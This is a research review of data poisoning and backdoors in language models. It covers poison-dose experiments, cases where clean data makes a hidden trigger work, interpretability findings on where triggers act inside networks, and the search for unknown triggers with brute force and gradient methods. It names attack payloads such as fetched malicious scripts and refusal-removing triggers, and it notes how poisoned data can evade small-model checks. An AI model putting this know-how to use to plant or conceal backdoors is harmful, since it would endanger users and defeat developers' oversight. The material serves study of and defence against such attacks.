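Souly and colleagues point out two large gaps in their own evidence. They tested a narrow set of simple behaviours, and they don't know whether more complicated ones need more data. Nor did they test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic training that turns a model into an assistant. (In a small simulation of that training, most of the language-switching backdoor disappeared.)

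Hu and colleagues changed both things at once. Their payload was the command that downloads and runs an attacker's script, and they tested the models after three further stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the ASR was zero at all three model sizes, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. These are their results for the rare-string trigger:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
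|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

A dash marks an untested combination. The largest model was tested with 250 documents and the folder-name trigger, and the ASR was again zero.

Part of the gap comes from document length. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But even at 2,500, the backdoor barely worked. It's unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from the harder payload and how much from the later training, because no experiment changed one without the other.

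The table is a weak test of whether a constant number of poisoned examples is enough for this payload, because each figure comes from a single training run. If a constant number were enough, the bottom row should be roughly level, but it jumps from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8%. Chance could easily account for the jump, since the ASR ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% when Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times with the same trigger and ten times as much poison.

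### The effect of model size

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, according to Souly and colleagues' summary. Bowen's team fine-tuned models that were already trained, a method Zhang and colleagues consider only an approximation of poisoned pretraining. In their pretraining experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-stealing attack, but they saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. They suggest their models may not have trained for long enough.

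Hu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because, in their main experiment, models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same 0.1% of poison (about 500,000 documents). With the folder-name trigger, the average ASR was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Individual runs of the middle model varied from 24% to 84%, but every run of the largest model exceeded 84%.

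Fine-tuning provides similar, tentative evidence. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 15 poisoned examples reliably backdoored an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 23 for a 1.5-billion-weight model. The experiment used only a few seeds.

The evidence that poisoning affects larger models less comes from attacks on beliefs. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text written as public discussion made models favour one company or product over another without any trigger. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about as strong in large models as in small ones, but clean instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. However, these models are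 all small, and ordinary training has more chances to correct an opinion that affects every answer on a subject than a response to a rare string. For trigger backdoors, most of the evidence suggests that a larger model learns from the same poison at least as easily.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

So far, clean data has made little difference to whether an attack works, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the attack works only because of the clean data.

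Clarke and colleagues' main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers, which were lists of integers and so contained no German, were the poisoned examples. For the clean examples, the same model continued sequences for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

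After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, adding clean data to a larger set of poisoned examples raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

The extra training that came with the larger dataset does not seem to explain the result, because training on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the full mixture still produced no German. Using 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones never raised the rate above 4%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate was zero with all clean or all poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned data. A second set of runs peaked with 35% poisoned data and reached only 36.7% with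 30%, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

The same thing happened without subliminal learning. After fine-tuning on 600 examples in which Michael asks for a bird and the model gives an obsolete name from an 1838 book, Qwen3-8B sounded as if it came from the 19th century in only 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asks and receives a bird name still in use raised the figure to 71.9%. Both rates are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers, and when people checked a sample of the Gemma answers it had marked as 19th-century, the main rater agreed with only 55.5%. The same judge was used throughout, so its leniency doesn't explain the increase.

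The effect also occurs in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then called 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a 7, although the poison contained none of those digits. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%.

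The kind of clean data matters as well as the amount. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions brought the rate of German replies back to zero. When Clarke and colleagues replaced only half, the rate fell but the backdoor remained. Removing the names from every example also eliminated the German replies. For the backdoor to form, the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger.

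### Why contrast helps

Every poisoned example in the German experiment contains both a number task and the trigger, the name Michael. Those examples alone don't show whether the hidden German trait belongs to the task or to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model that has one weight for the task and one for the trigger.

A small invented example shows the idea. Let the output be 1 for German and 0 for English. Let the task have a strength of 3 and the trigger a strength of 1, since a whole prompt about number sequences affects the network more than a single name does. Each poisoned example then requires

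3 × w_task + 1 × w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Fine-tuning starts from a working model and tends to favour small changes, which the regression represents by penalising the sum of the squared weights. The smallest solution is w_task = 0.3 and w_trigger = 0.1, with a sum of squares of 0.1. Putting everything on the trigger, with weights of 0 and 1, fits the data equally well but has a sum of squares of 1. The task therefore accounts for most of the trait in the fitted model. When Michael later asks for a short story, the prompt contains no number task, so the output is only 0.1.

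Now add clean examples with the same task, no trigger and an output of 0:

3 × w_task + 0 × w_trigger = 0

This means w_task must be 0, so by the first equation w_trigger must be 1. The same request for a story now produces an output of 1, because the clean examples have ruled out the easier explanation of the poisoned examples, which haven't changed.

Clarke and colleagues' full version doesn't require a perfect fit. It gives the fraction L of the trait that should appear when a chat prompt contains the trigger:

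L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty holds back the task weight and the trigger weight, respectively, and a is much smaller because the task is the stronger feature. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

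The formula, which the researchers call a simplified hypothesis, reproduces the general shape of the results but misses some of them. It predicts that poisoned data alone would never have much effect, yet Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. It also doesn't explain why the German result disappeared when the researchers switched to a simpler training algorithm.

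### Fitting the two findings together

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly matters, while Clarke and colleagues found that it can be essential. Both may be true, because in the regression formula, once there are plenty of matching clean examples, the last term in the denominator is close to zero and L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. With the same illustrative constants, increasing the clean examples from 100,000 to 10 million raises L only from 0.76 to 0.77, while cutting the poisoned examples from 5,000 to 500 lowers it to 0.25.

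Judging from the designs of the two studies, Souly and colleagues' experiments probably had enough contrast from the start between examples with and without the trigger. Their poisoned pretraining documents opened with ordinary prose, and the rest of the dataset was full of such prose continuing normally. In the Llama tests, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused. Souly and colleagues increased only the other clean data, the harmless instructions, a hundredfold. However, Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with adapters on two small language models and did no pretraining.

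The studies agree that some minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary. With 100,000 clean examples, Clarke and colleagues' Qwen model learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones and began to answer in German at about 500. Near that minimum, adding clean examples did weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate reached 10% to 24% when there were 25,000 clean ones and at most 2% when there were 200,000. The attack weakened when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. An average of one per batch can't be a general requirement, because Souly and colleagues used batches of a single example for GPT-3.5's German backdoor, so most updates involved no poison. A likely reason for the difference is that an actual German reply teaches the behaviour much more directly than a list of numbers.

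Clean data may also weaken the effect of poisoned data in preference training. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's finding that a universal backdoor for harmful requests failed when fewer than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

If the poison is strong enough to work alone, clean data instead keeps the behaviour hidden when the trigger is absent. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions became misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. They then added an arbitrary tag to 6,000 such examples as a trigger and mixed in 30,000 clean ones. The misalignment rate was about 40% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, slightly below the original model's rate. Similarly, in the *SilentCall* experiments, agents trained on more poisoned than benign examples tended to show the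 behaviour without the trigger, which made them easy to catch.

A developer might check a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues warn that this check can miss a backdoor that appears only after the developer mixes the data with clean examples of the same kind. The poisoned data from the German experiment would have looked harmless in such a check, and the bird-name data almost harmless.

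## How a trigger works inside the network

Researchers who have looked inside backdoored language models mostly find that the trigger works at least partly through components the model also uses for ordinary text. If the trigger instead had its own separate network, as in Gu and colleagues' comparison, a defender could find and delete it.

### The parts of the network

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

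Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms the list at each position separately. At each position, a head scores the relevance of every earlier token and copies in a mixture of their information, weighted by those scores. Heads and MLPs add their results to the same running list, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt.

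### Models released with harmless triggers

Much of the best evidence comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Its developers planted two triggers in the pretraining text, each made of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French, the other to German. In a typical poisoned passage, an English sentence about storing "large volumes" breaks off, the trigger follows, and the sentence continues in French with "de données". *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the triggers work on up to 99% of prompts. Researchers can therefore study a backdoor learned during pretraining whose payload is harmless and easy to measure.

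Apertus, another open model family, also has a planted trigger, meant to make it reply in German. Its pretraining data contained only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger didn't work reliably in early tests by Antoun and colleagues, who think the small number of examples is a plausible reason.

### Patching and ablation

A component may respond strongly to a trigger without affecting the payload. Researchers find out which components matter by intervening in the calculation, usually with activation patching or ablation.

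Activation patching takes three runs of the model. The first uses a triggered prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted version in which the trigger no longer works, for instance because random noise has replaced it. The third repeats the corrupted run but swaps in the saved activation of one component. If the payload returns, that component carries information about the trigger.

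Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured the result with D, the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones:

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted) × 100%

In the experiments, D had a median of about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place, a difference of 6.4. If patching one component raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, it would recover 4.0 of that 6.4, or about 62%.

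In ablation, by contrast, the researcher starts with a triggered run and disables one component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average or corrupted value. If the payload disappears, the component was necessary, but it may not be specific to the backdoor, since disabling a component that all the model's output depends on will also stop the payload. If the payload remains, the component may still contribute to it, because other components may do the same job.

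The choice of corruption also affects the results. Kulumba and colleagues inspected ten outputs from runs with noise, and six were degenerate text such as repeated characters or fragments of code. When they repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise, some figures for the early layers changed a lot, but the overall pattern held.

### From the trigger to the payload

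Kulumba and colleagues traced English prompts ending with Gaperon's French trigger, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", through the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The model splits the trigger into nine tokens.

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position. No head tested recovered more than about 3% of the effect alone, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The order of the tokens within each word matters. With the intact trigger, 98% of prompts favoured French, but only 12% did when its nine tokens were shuffled. Rearranging whole words made much less difference. Every order worked at least 96% of the time except the exact reverse, which worked 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the words together, which would make word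 order mostly irrelevant.

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the last position's activation, and no MLP strengthens it. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, a type of simple classifier, to distinguish activations from French and English text. The probes recognised real French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they mostly classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, then switched to French at the end. A defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the signal runs at right angles to the direction that normally separates the two languages. They couldn't confirm this because that direction was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29.

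In the last layer, the MLP converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Patching this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17 together recovered another 22%, but this figure varied widely between prompts, and the heads' role is unclear.

Corrupting the last position's activation at any single layer removed nearly all of the preference for French. This was inevitable in the last layer because the model predicts the next token from that position. The result is more informative for the middle layers, since later heads could have gathered information from the trigger's tokens again but evidently didn't. However, corrupting this activation is a poor way to remove the backdoor, because it also carries information the model uses to continue the text, and the output can become nonsense.

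To find a smaller target, Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few components called features. In layer 15, some features of the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet deleting them barely affected the language switch, so a feature that detects the trigger well may do little to control the payload. Deleting selected features from the residual stream at the same layer, however, cut the rate of French output from 82% to 3% and German output from 92% to zero.

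### Heads shared with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Gaperon triggers use the same attention heads that normally set the output language. To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with invented Latin phrases and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they patched activations from prompts in the target language into English prompts, with no triggers in either. They then compared the top ten heads from each test.

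Their measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten with x heads in common,

J = x / (20 − x)

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models and two languages, which means that three to six of the ten trigger heads were also on the language list. In the model with 8 billion weights, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German, whereas two random sets of ten from its 1,024 heads would share 0.1 on average. The overlap is much too large to be chance, but it is far from complete.

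Gaperon uses many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, for which it has no triggers. This suggests that the model had a general mechanism for choosing its output language and that training linked the triggers to it.

The ablation results are less consistent. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think training on so much French gave these models other ways to produce it. If so, the shared heads can carry the French signal, but the backdoor doesn't depend on them.

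The two accounts of the French trigger also differ on some details, although they concern the same model. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest shared heads in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no component in that range that strengthened the signal. The two teams used different corrupted prompts and different measures of the output, which might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

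### Where other studies find the backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied backdoors planted in fine-tuning. They trained adapters for two chat models on 1,000 examples, about 10% of them poisoned. To rank the attention heads, they inserted each head's average activation on triggered prompts into runs without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the payload became. They then disabled the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, on triggered prompts:

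| Model | Payload | ASR before | ASR with 32 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Labels world news as sport | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Always gives the same refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Labels world news as sport | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Always gives the same refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 78.9% | 54.3% |

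The paper's headline result, that ablating about 3% of heads can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%, holds for two of the six backdoors. Even the 69.5% figure overstates the effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a reproduction in which the ablated Llama model still refused about 99% of triggered prompts. Some refusals were worded differently, so they no longer matched the exact sentence the test checked for.

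A second experiment gives better evidence that these heads carry the signal. Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 32 heads and inserted the sum into a single activation during runs without a trigger. The attack success rate rose from zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the model and payload. Sums from randomly chosen heads had little effect.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also tested Qwen2.5-7B with a trigger phrase giving the current year as 2024, and reports that disabling a single head in certain layers lowered the ASR by 38% to 60%. When Yu and colleagues disabled their top one or two heads in the same model, with nearly the same trigger phrase, the ASR stayed at 100%. However, Yu and colleagues deleted each head's output, while *Backdoor Collapse* made the head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

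Other researchers locate the backdoor mainly in MLPs. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. The output's average toxicity score, their measure of attack success, was only 0.29. Replacing the outputs of the second- and third-layer MLPs with their averages lowered it to 0.12, while ablating any component after layer 8 had little effect. The first layer's MLP seemed even more important, but without it the model no longer wrote coherent language.

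Two studies of Qwen models suggest that backdoors operate mainly in later layers. Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), cited in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that signs of the backdoor were concentrated in deeper layers and depended on the trigger's complexity. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing two models doesn't separate the trigger's mechanism from everything else that poisoning changed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* avoids this problem by patching within a backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B. It finds the largest effect in mid-to-late MLPs, around layers 14 to 25, though this result comes from a single training run.

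### Why the locations differ

Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies examine different steps. In the Gaperon models, the representation of the trigger forms in the first quarter of the network, while most of the heads that influence the output language are near the end, so both "early" and "late" would correctly describe the same backdoor. This doesn't easily explain why Lamparth and Reuel found nothing important after layer 8, although several late components might have been doing the same job, and their backdoor was weak to begin with.

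The type of model clearly matters. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the same training recipe and harmful payload produced an attack success rate of 3.5% in the ablated Llama model and 54.3% in the ablated Qwen model. They judged their second experiment slightly less effective on Qwen too, and suggested this may be because Qwen's attention heads share some weights. The payload probably matters too, since the fixed refusal was the hardest to suppress in both models. But each payload had its own trigger and dataset, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

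The training stage is a plausible explanation with little direct evidence. Gaperon's triggers date from pretraining, when every weight was still changing, whereas an adapter changes a model only where it is attached. Lamparth and Reuel found that freezing any one of four MLPs during poisoned fine-tuning cut the ASR from 0.29 to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though three of the four were in later layers that had seemed unimportant. In much smaller models, a weak backdoor formed even with all the MLPs frozen. The location of a backdoor seems to depend partly on which weights were free to change, but none of these studies planted the same backdoor at two stages and compared the results.

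Trigger type is the least explored explanation. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) used a year as the trigger for insecure database code in a model with 360 million weights. The backdoor appeared as a consistent shift in activations at all four layers examined, from layer 14 to layer 26. The study didn't examine earlier layers or compare the year with a rare phrase, so it can't show whether contextual triggers work at different layers from rare phrases.

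### Structural embedding

A backdoor is structurally embedded if the weights that carry it also serve ordinary tasks, so that nobody can remove it without harming those tasks. On one interpretation of the evidence, the model may recognise the trigger using weights, or combinations of weights, that it rarely uses on clean text, but it produces the payload using circuits that ordinary tasks need. No single study establishes both claims.

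The best evidence for the first comes from the shuffled triggers. Kulumba and colleagues tested all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and none had a noticeable effect when the trigger's tokens were in the wrong order. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, where some heads concentrate on the trigger's tokens when the trigger is present. The heads are active at other times too, but clean text rarely contains the particular combination of tokens that sets off this response. The argument is weaker for triggers made of ordinary words, because clean text will sometimes contain them.

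The overlap between trigger heads and language heads is the most direct evidence that the payload uses shared circuits. Gaperon's last layer provides further evidence. Antoun and colleagues found that the features there most associated with the French trigger mainly promoted common French words, and deleting them didn't reduce the amount of French. By that layer, the trigger's signal had apparently become an ordinary signal to write in French. Iwahana and colleagues found that different triggers for the same harmful payload change the activations in different ways in the lower layers but in similar ways from the middle layers onwards. We would expect this if recognition is specific to each trigger and the payload is shared, though similar outputs could also account for some of the similarity. Ablation can also have the side effects expected from shared circuits. In the LessWrong reproduction,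 disabling as few as two heads made Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts worse.

Some backdoors, however, may be easier to separate from the rest of the model. Lamparth and Reuel more than halved their backdoor's ASR by ablating two MLPs, which raised perplexity by only about 9%. The case for borrowed circuits also rests heavily on language switching, a payload that requires an existing skill. A fixed sentence or a string of gibberish may depend much less on existing skills. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful payloads borrow existing circuits or require dedicated ones.

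The researchers in all these studies knew the trigger, and patching requires a triggered prompt. Antoun and colleagues approximated a blind search by training some of their autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders still learned features that could switch the output language, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify which features connected the trigger to the switch.

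## What knowing the trigger gives the attacker

An attacker who has planted a backdoor can set off its payload on the first try by sending the model a prompt that contains the trigger. Someone who planted nothing has to find an input that breaks the model, which is much easier with white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights and compute gradients through them. Knowing the trigger is about as useful as white-box access for setting off the planted payload, but it is of very little use for anything else.

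Suppose three people want a chatbot to answer a harmful request. An outsider with ordinary access has to try one prompt after another. Someone with the weights can calculate which changes to the prompt would make a refusal less likely, and can do so on their own computer, out of the operator's sight. The poisoner chose a trigger before training and only has to type it.

| | Outsider | Holder of the weights | Poisoner |
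|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a working input | Trial and error | Gradients | Chosen before training |
| Prompts sent to the chatbot | Often many | Few | One |
| Available payloads | Any that trial and error turns up | Any that the search can reach | The planted one |
| Private testing | No | Yes | No |

Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) directly compare the last two columns in *Competition Report*. They poisoned five copies of Llama-2, a model with 7 billion weights, so that a different trigger removed each copy's refusals. Contestants received the weights and looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the replies as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. On one copy, the planted trigger brought the average score down to −12.0, while the best of the 12 entries reached only −7.0. On three copies, the best entry came within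 0.3 points of the planted trigger. On the last copy, the winning team found a string that scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger.

White-box search therefore found triggers almost as effective as the ones the poisoner knew from the start, but rarely better. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the preference data to make the backdoors strong, which favoured the planted triggers. But the contestants could compare the five copies with one another, which someone with the weights of only one model couldn't do.

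The poisoner can't read the weights and may not know whether the attack worked. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents always created the gibberish backdoor and 100 never did, so an attacker who can't tell how many of their pages entered the dataset can't predict the result. Chance also affects the outcome, and one of Hu and colleagues' backdoors varied widely in strength when they repeated the training. The poisoner can try the trigger once the model is public, but doing so leaves the trigger in the operator's logs. Li, Yang and colleagues, who studied the backdoor that lengthens replies, assume an attacker with no access to the deployed system. Such an attacker depends on honest users to set off the backdoor and may never learn whether it worked.

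The poisoner is also limited to the planted payload, whereas someone with the weights can choose a new target at any time. A broad payload makes this less of a limitation. A trigger that removes refusals works for any harmful request, and the malicious command in Hu and colleagues' work fetched a script that the attacker could later change.

If a model is already easy to jailbreak, a secret trigger that removes its refusals gives an attacker little extra. Outsiders can compute a jailbreak on an open model and try it on a closed one. But a jailbreak doesn't help an attacker who wants honest users to receive insecure code, because those users won't type it.

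### The defender's search

Developers have the weights of their own models but don't know the trigger. Reconstructing an unknown trigger from the trained model is called trigger inversion, and the simplest method is to try everything. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, the search looks like this:

100,000³ = 10^15 candidates

10^15 / 1,000 tries a second = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years

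At the same speed, finding a one-token trigger would take at most 100 seconds, a two-token trigger 116 days, and a four-token trigger about 3 billion years. The defender also needs a way to recognise the payload after each try.

The search is shorter if near misses also activate the backdoor. Suppose any two of the three tokens, in their right places, are enough. About 300,000 of the 10^15 candidates would then work. A random search would find one after about 3.3 billion tries on average, which would take 39 days.

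Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how often an incomplete trigger activates the backdoor in models they had backdoored at Microsoft. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, five tokens in all, and they tested random selections of those tokens. In a small Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with an incomplete trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even substitute words chosen to differ from the planted trigger drew harmful replies from backdoored models. Defenders can't count on inexact triggers working, since an attacker with enough control over the data can train the model to ignore them by adding examples that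 pair similar phrases with normal replies.

### Searching with gradients

Gradients make the search much faster. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several methods, of which greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) was the most successful. The list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer is called its embedding. The gradient shows how the loss on the payload would change if an embedding in the prompt moved slightly. For swapping the token at one position for another token v, this gives the estimate

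change in loss ≈ (embedding of v − embedding of the current token) · gradient at that position

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A single gradient calculation provides such an estimate for every token at every position, or 300,000 possible swaps for a three-token string. The estimates are rough, so GCG shortlists the most promising swaps, runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best and starts again. If a search took 500 rounds with 500 tests in each, it would need 250,000 tries, or about four minutes at the earlier speed.

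The loss measures only how likely the payload is, so the search will accept any input that produces it. Even unpoisoned models have odd strings that push them into a given output. If just one in a billion three-token strings did this, there would be a million such strings besides the planted trigger. Training also doesn't make the trigger the most effective of them. Maloyan and colleagues could often make the payload even more likely by slightly changing a planted trigger.

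The analysis covered the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers had fine-tuned a Pythia model to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 payloads. Contestants received all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to supply triggers for the other 80. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload, and another measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

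The winning team used a version of GCG and scored 0.987 for the payloads and 0.167 for the triggers. Random sentences of a similar kind would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for the triggers, because some wording overlaps by chance. The winners could therefore produce nearly every payload while learning almost nothing about the organisers' triggers. Most teams came close to a perfect payload score, and Maloyan and colleagues say that even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could do so. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), which covers experiments from the same challenge, suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but does not test this.

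Contestants in Rando and colleagues' competition came much closer to the planted triggers. The runner-up found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark at the end of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. These hints helped him guess missing pieces such as "Global".

Comparing the copies helped even more. All five started from the same model, and the top two teams assumed that the embeddings of trigger tokens would have moved unusually far in the copy trained on them. For four of the five copies, the winning team narrowed the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. That leaves between 39 million and 916 million possible five-token strings, which would take 11 hours to 11 days to test at 1,000 a second. The string that outperformed a planted trigger came from a gradient-guided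 search instead, and it shared no token with that trigger. Rando and colleagues doubt that a real defender would have several copies of a model with different backdoors.

In a July 2026 post on LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a test without such copies. They backdoored six open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, in various ways. GCG found strings that stopped the models from refusing, but recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The researchers then rewarded the search for also changing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. This produced better jailbreaks, but the recovery rate was still 0%.

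Hughes and colleagues' third method uses curvature, which describes how the gradient changes. They suspected that a planted trigger disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, while a jailbreak only weakens the refusals. They scanned the vocabulary for tokens with this effect, combining the curvature score with a direct measure of refusal, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but the scan scores one token at a time, so it's uncertain how well it would work for a longer phrase, let alone a writing style.

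They also tried tokens one by one and counted how often the model complied. In most of the poisoned models, the planted trigger had a high ASR, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked in the middle. A defender with a list of tokens ranked by ASR would know that the model was easy to jailbreak but couldn't tell which token the attacker had planted.

Li, Yang and colleagues report more success with a search that penalises one kind of false lead. Suppose a backdoor makes a model classify negative reviews as positive. A simple search will rank words like "fabulous" highest, because they make any review sound more positive. The penalty lowers the score of words that affect the model's activations in the same way as real features of a positive review. In earlier work that Li, Yang and colleagues cite, the penalty moved the true trigger, "seriously", from 830th to second among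 30,000 tokens. They say that an adapted version also recovers the triggers of their long-reply backdoors. For both versions, the defender needs a small set of clean examples and must choose a payload to look for. These experiments covered classification and reply length, so they don't show whether the penalty would screen out jailbreaks.

When the trigger is a concept, such as the year being 2028, there is no fixed string to recover. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for a change to the model's activations that would produce a known payload, then comparing that change with sparse autoencoder features to interpret it. The method identified the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

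### Searching without knowing the payload

All of these searches start from a known or suspected payload. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. One reason is that every model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. A prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:", for example, makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for anything that changes the model's behaviour would find huge numbers of these, and the defender would need some idea of what the attacker wants to tell them from a real attack. The other reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until someone uses the trigger. Hughes and colleagues also assume that the defender can't see the training data, since the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples or the defender may work for a different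 organisation.

Their own backdoors did leave traces. Compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, the poisoned ones scored from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They were also much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. Their scores on three other benchmarks barely changed, and in most of the models the strength of the refusal direction was nearly the same as in the clean version. A developer who noticed such oddities could suspect a problem, but they don't reveal the trigger, and innocent mistakes in fine-tuning might cause some of them. Hughes and colleagues attribute the damage to their crude, cheap fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would deploy a model so visibly damaged, but a careful attacker would presumably do less damage.

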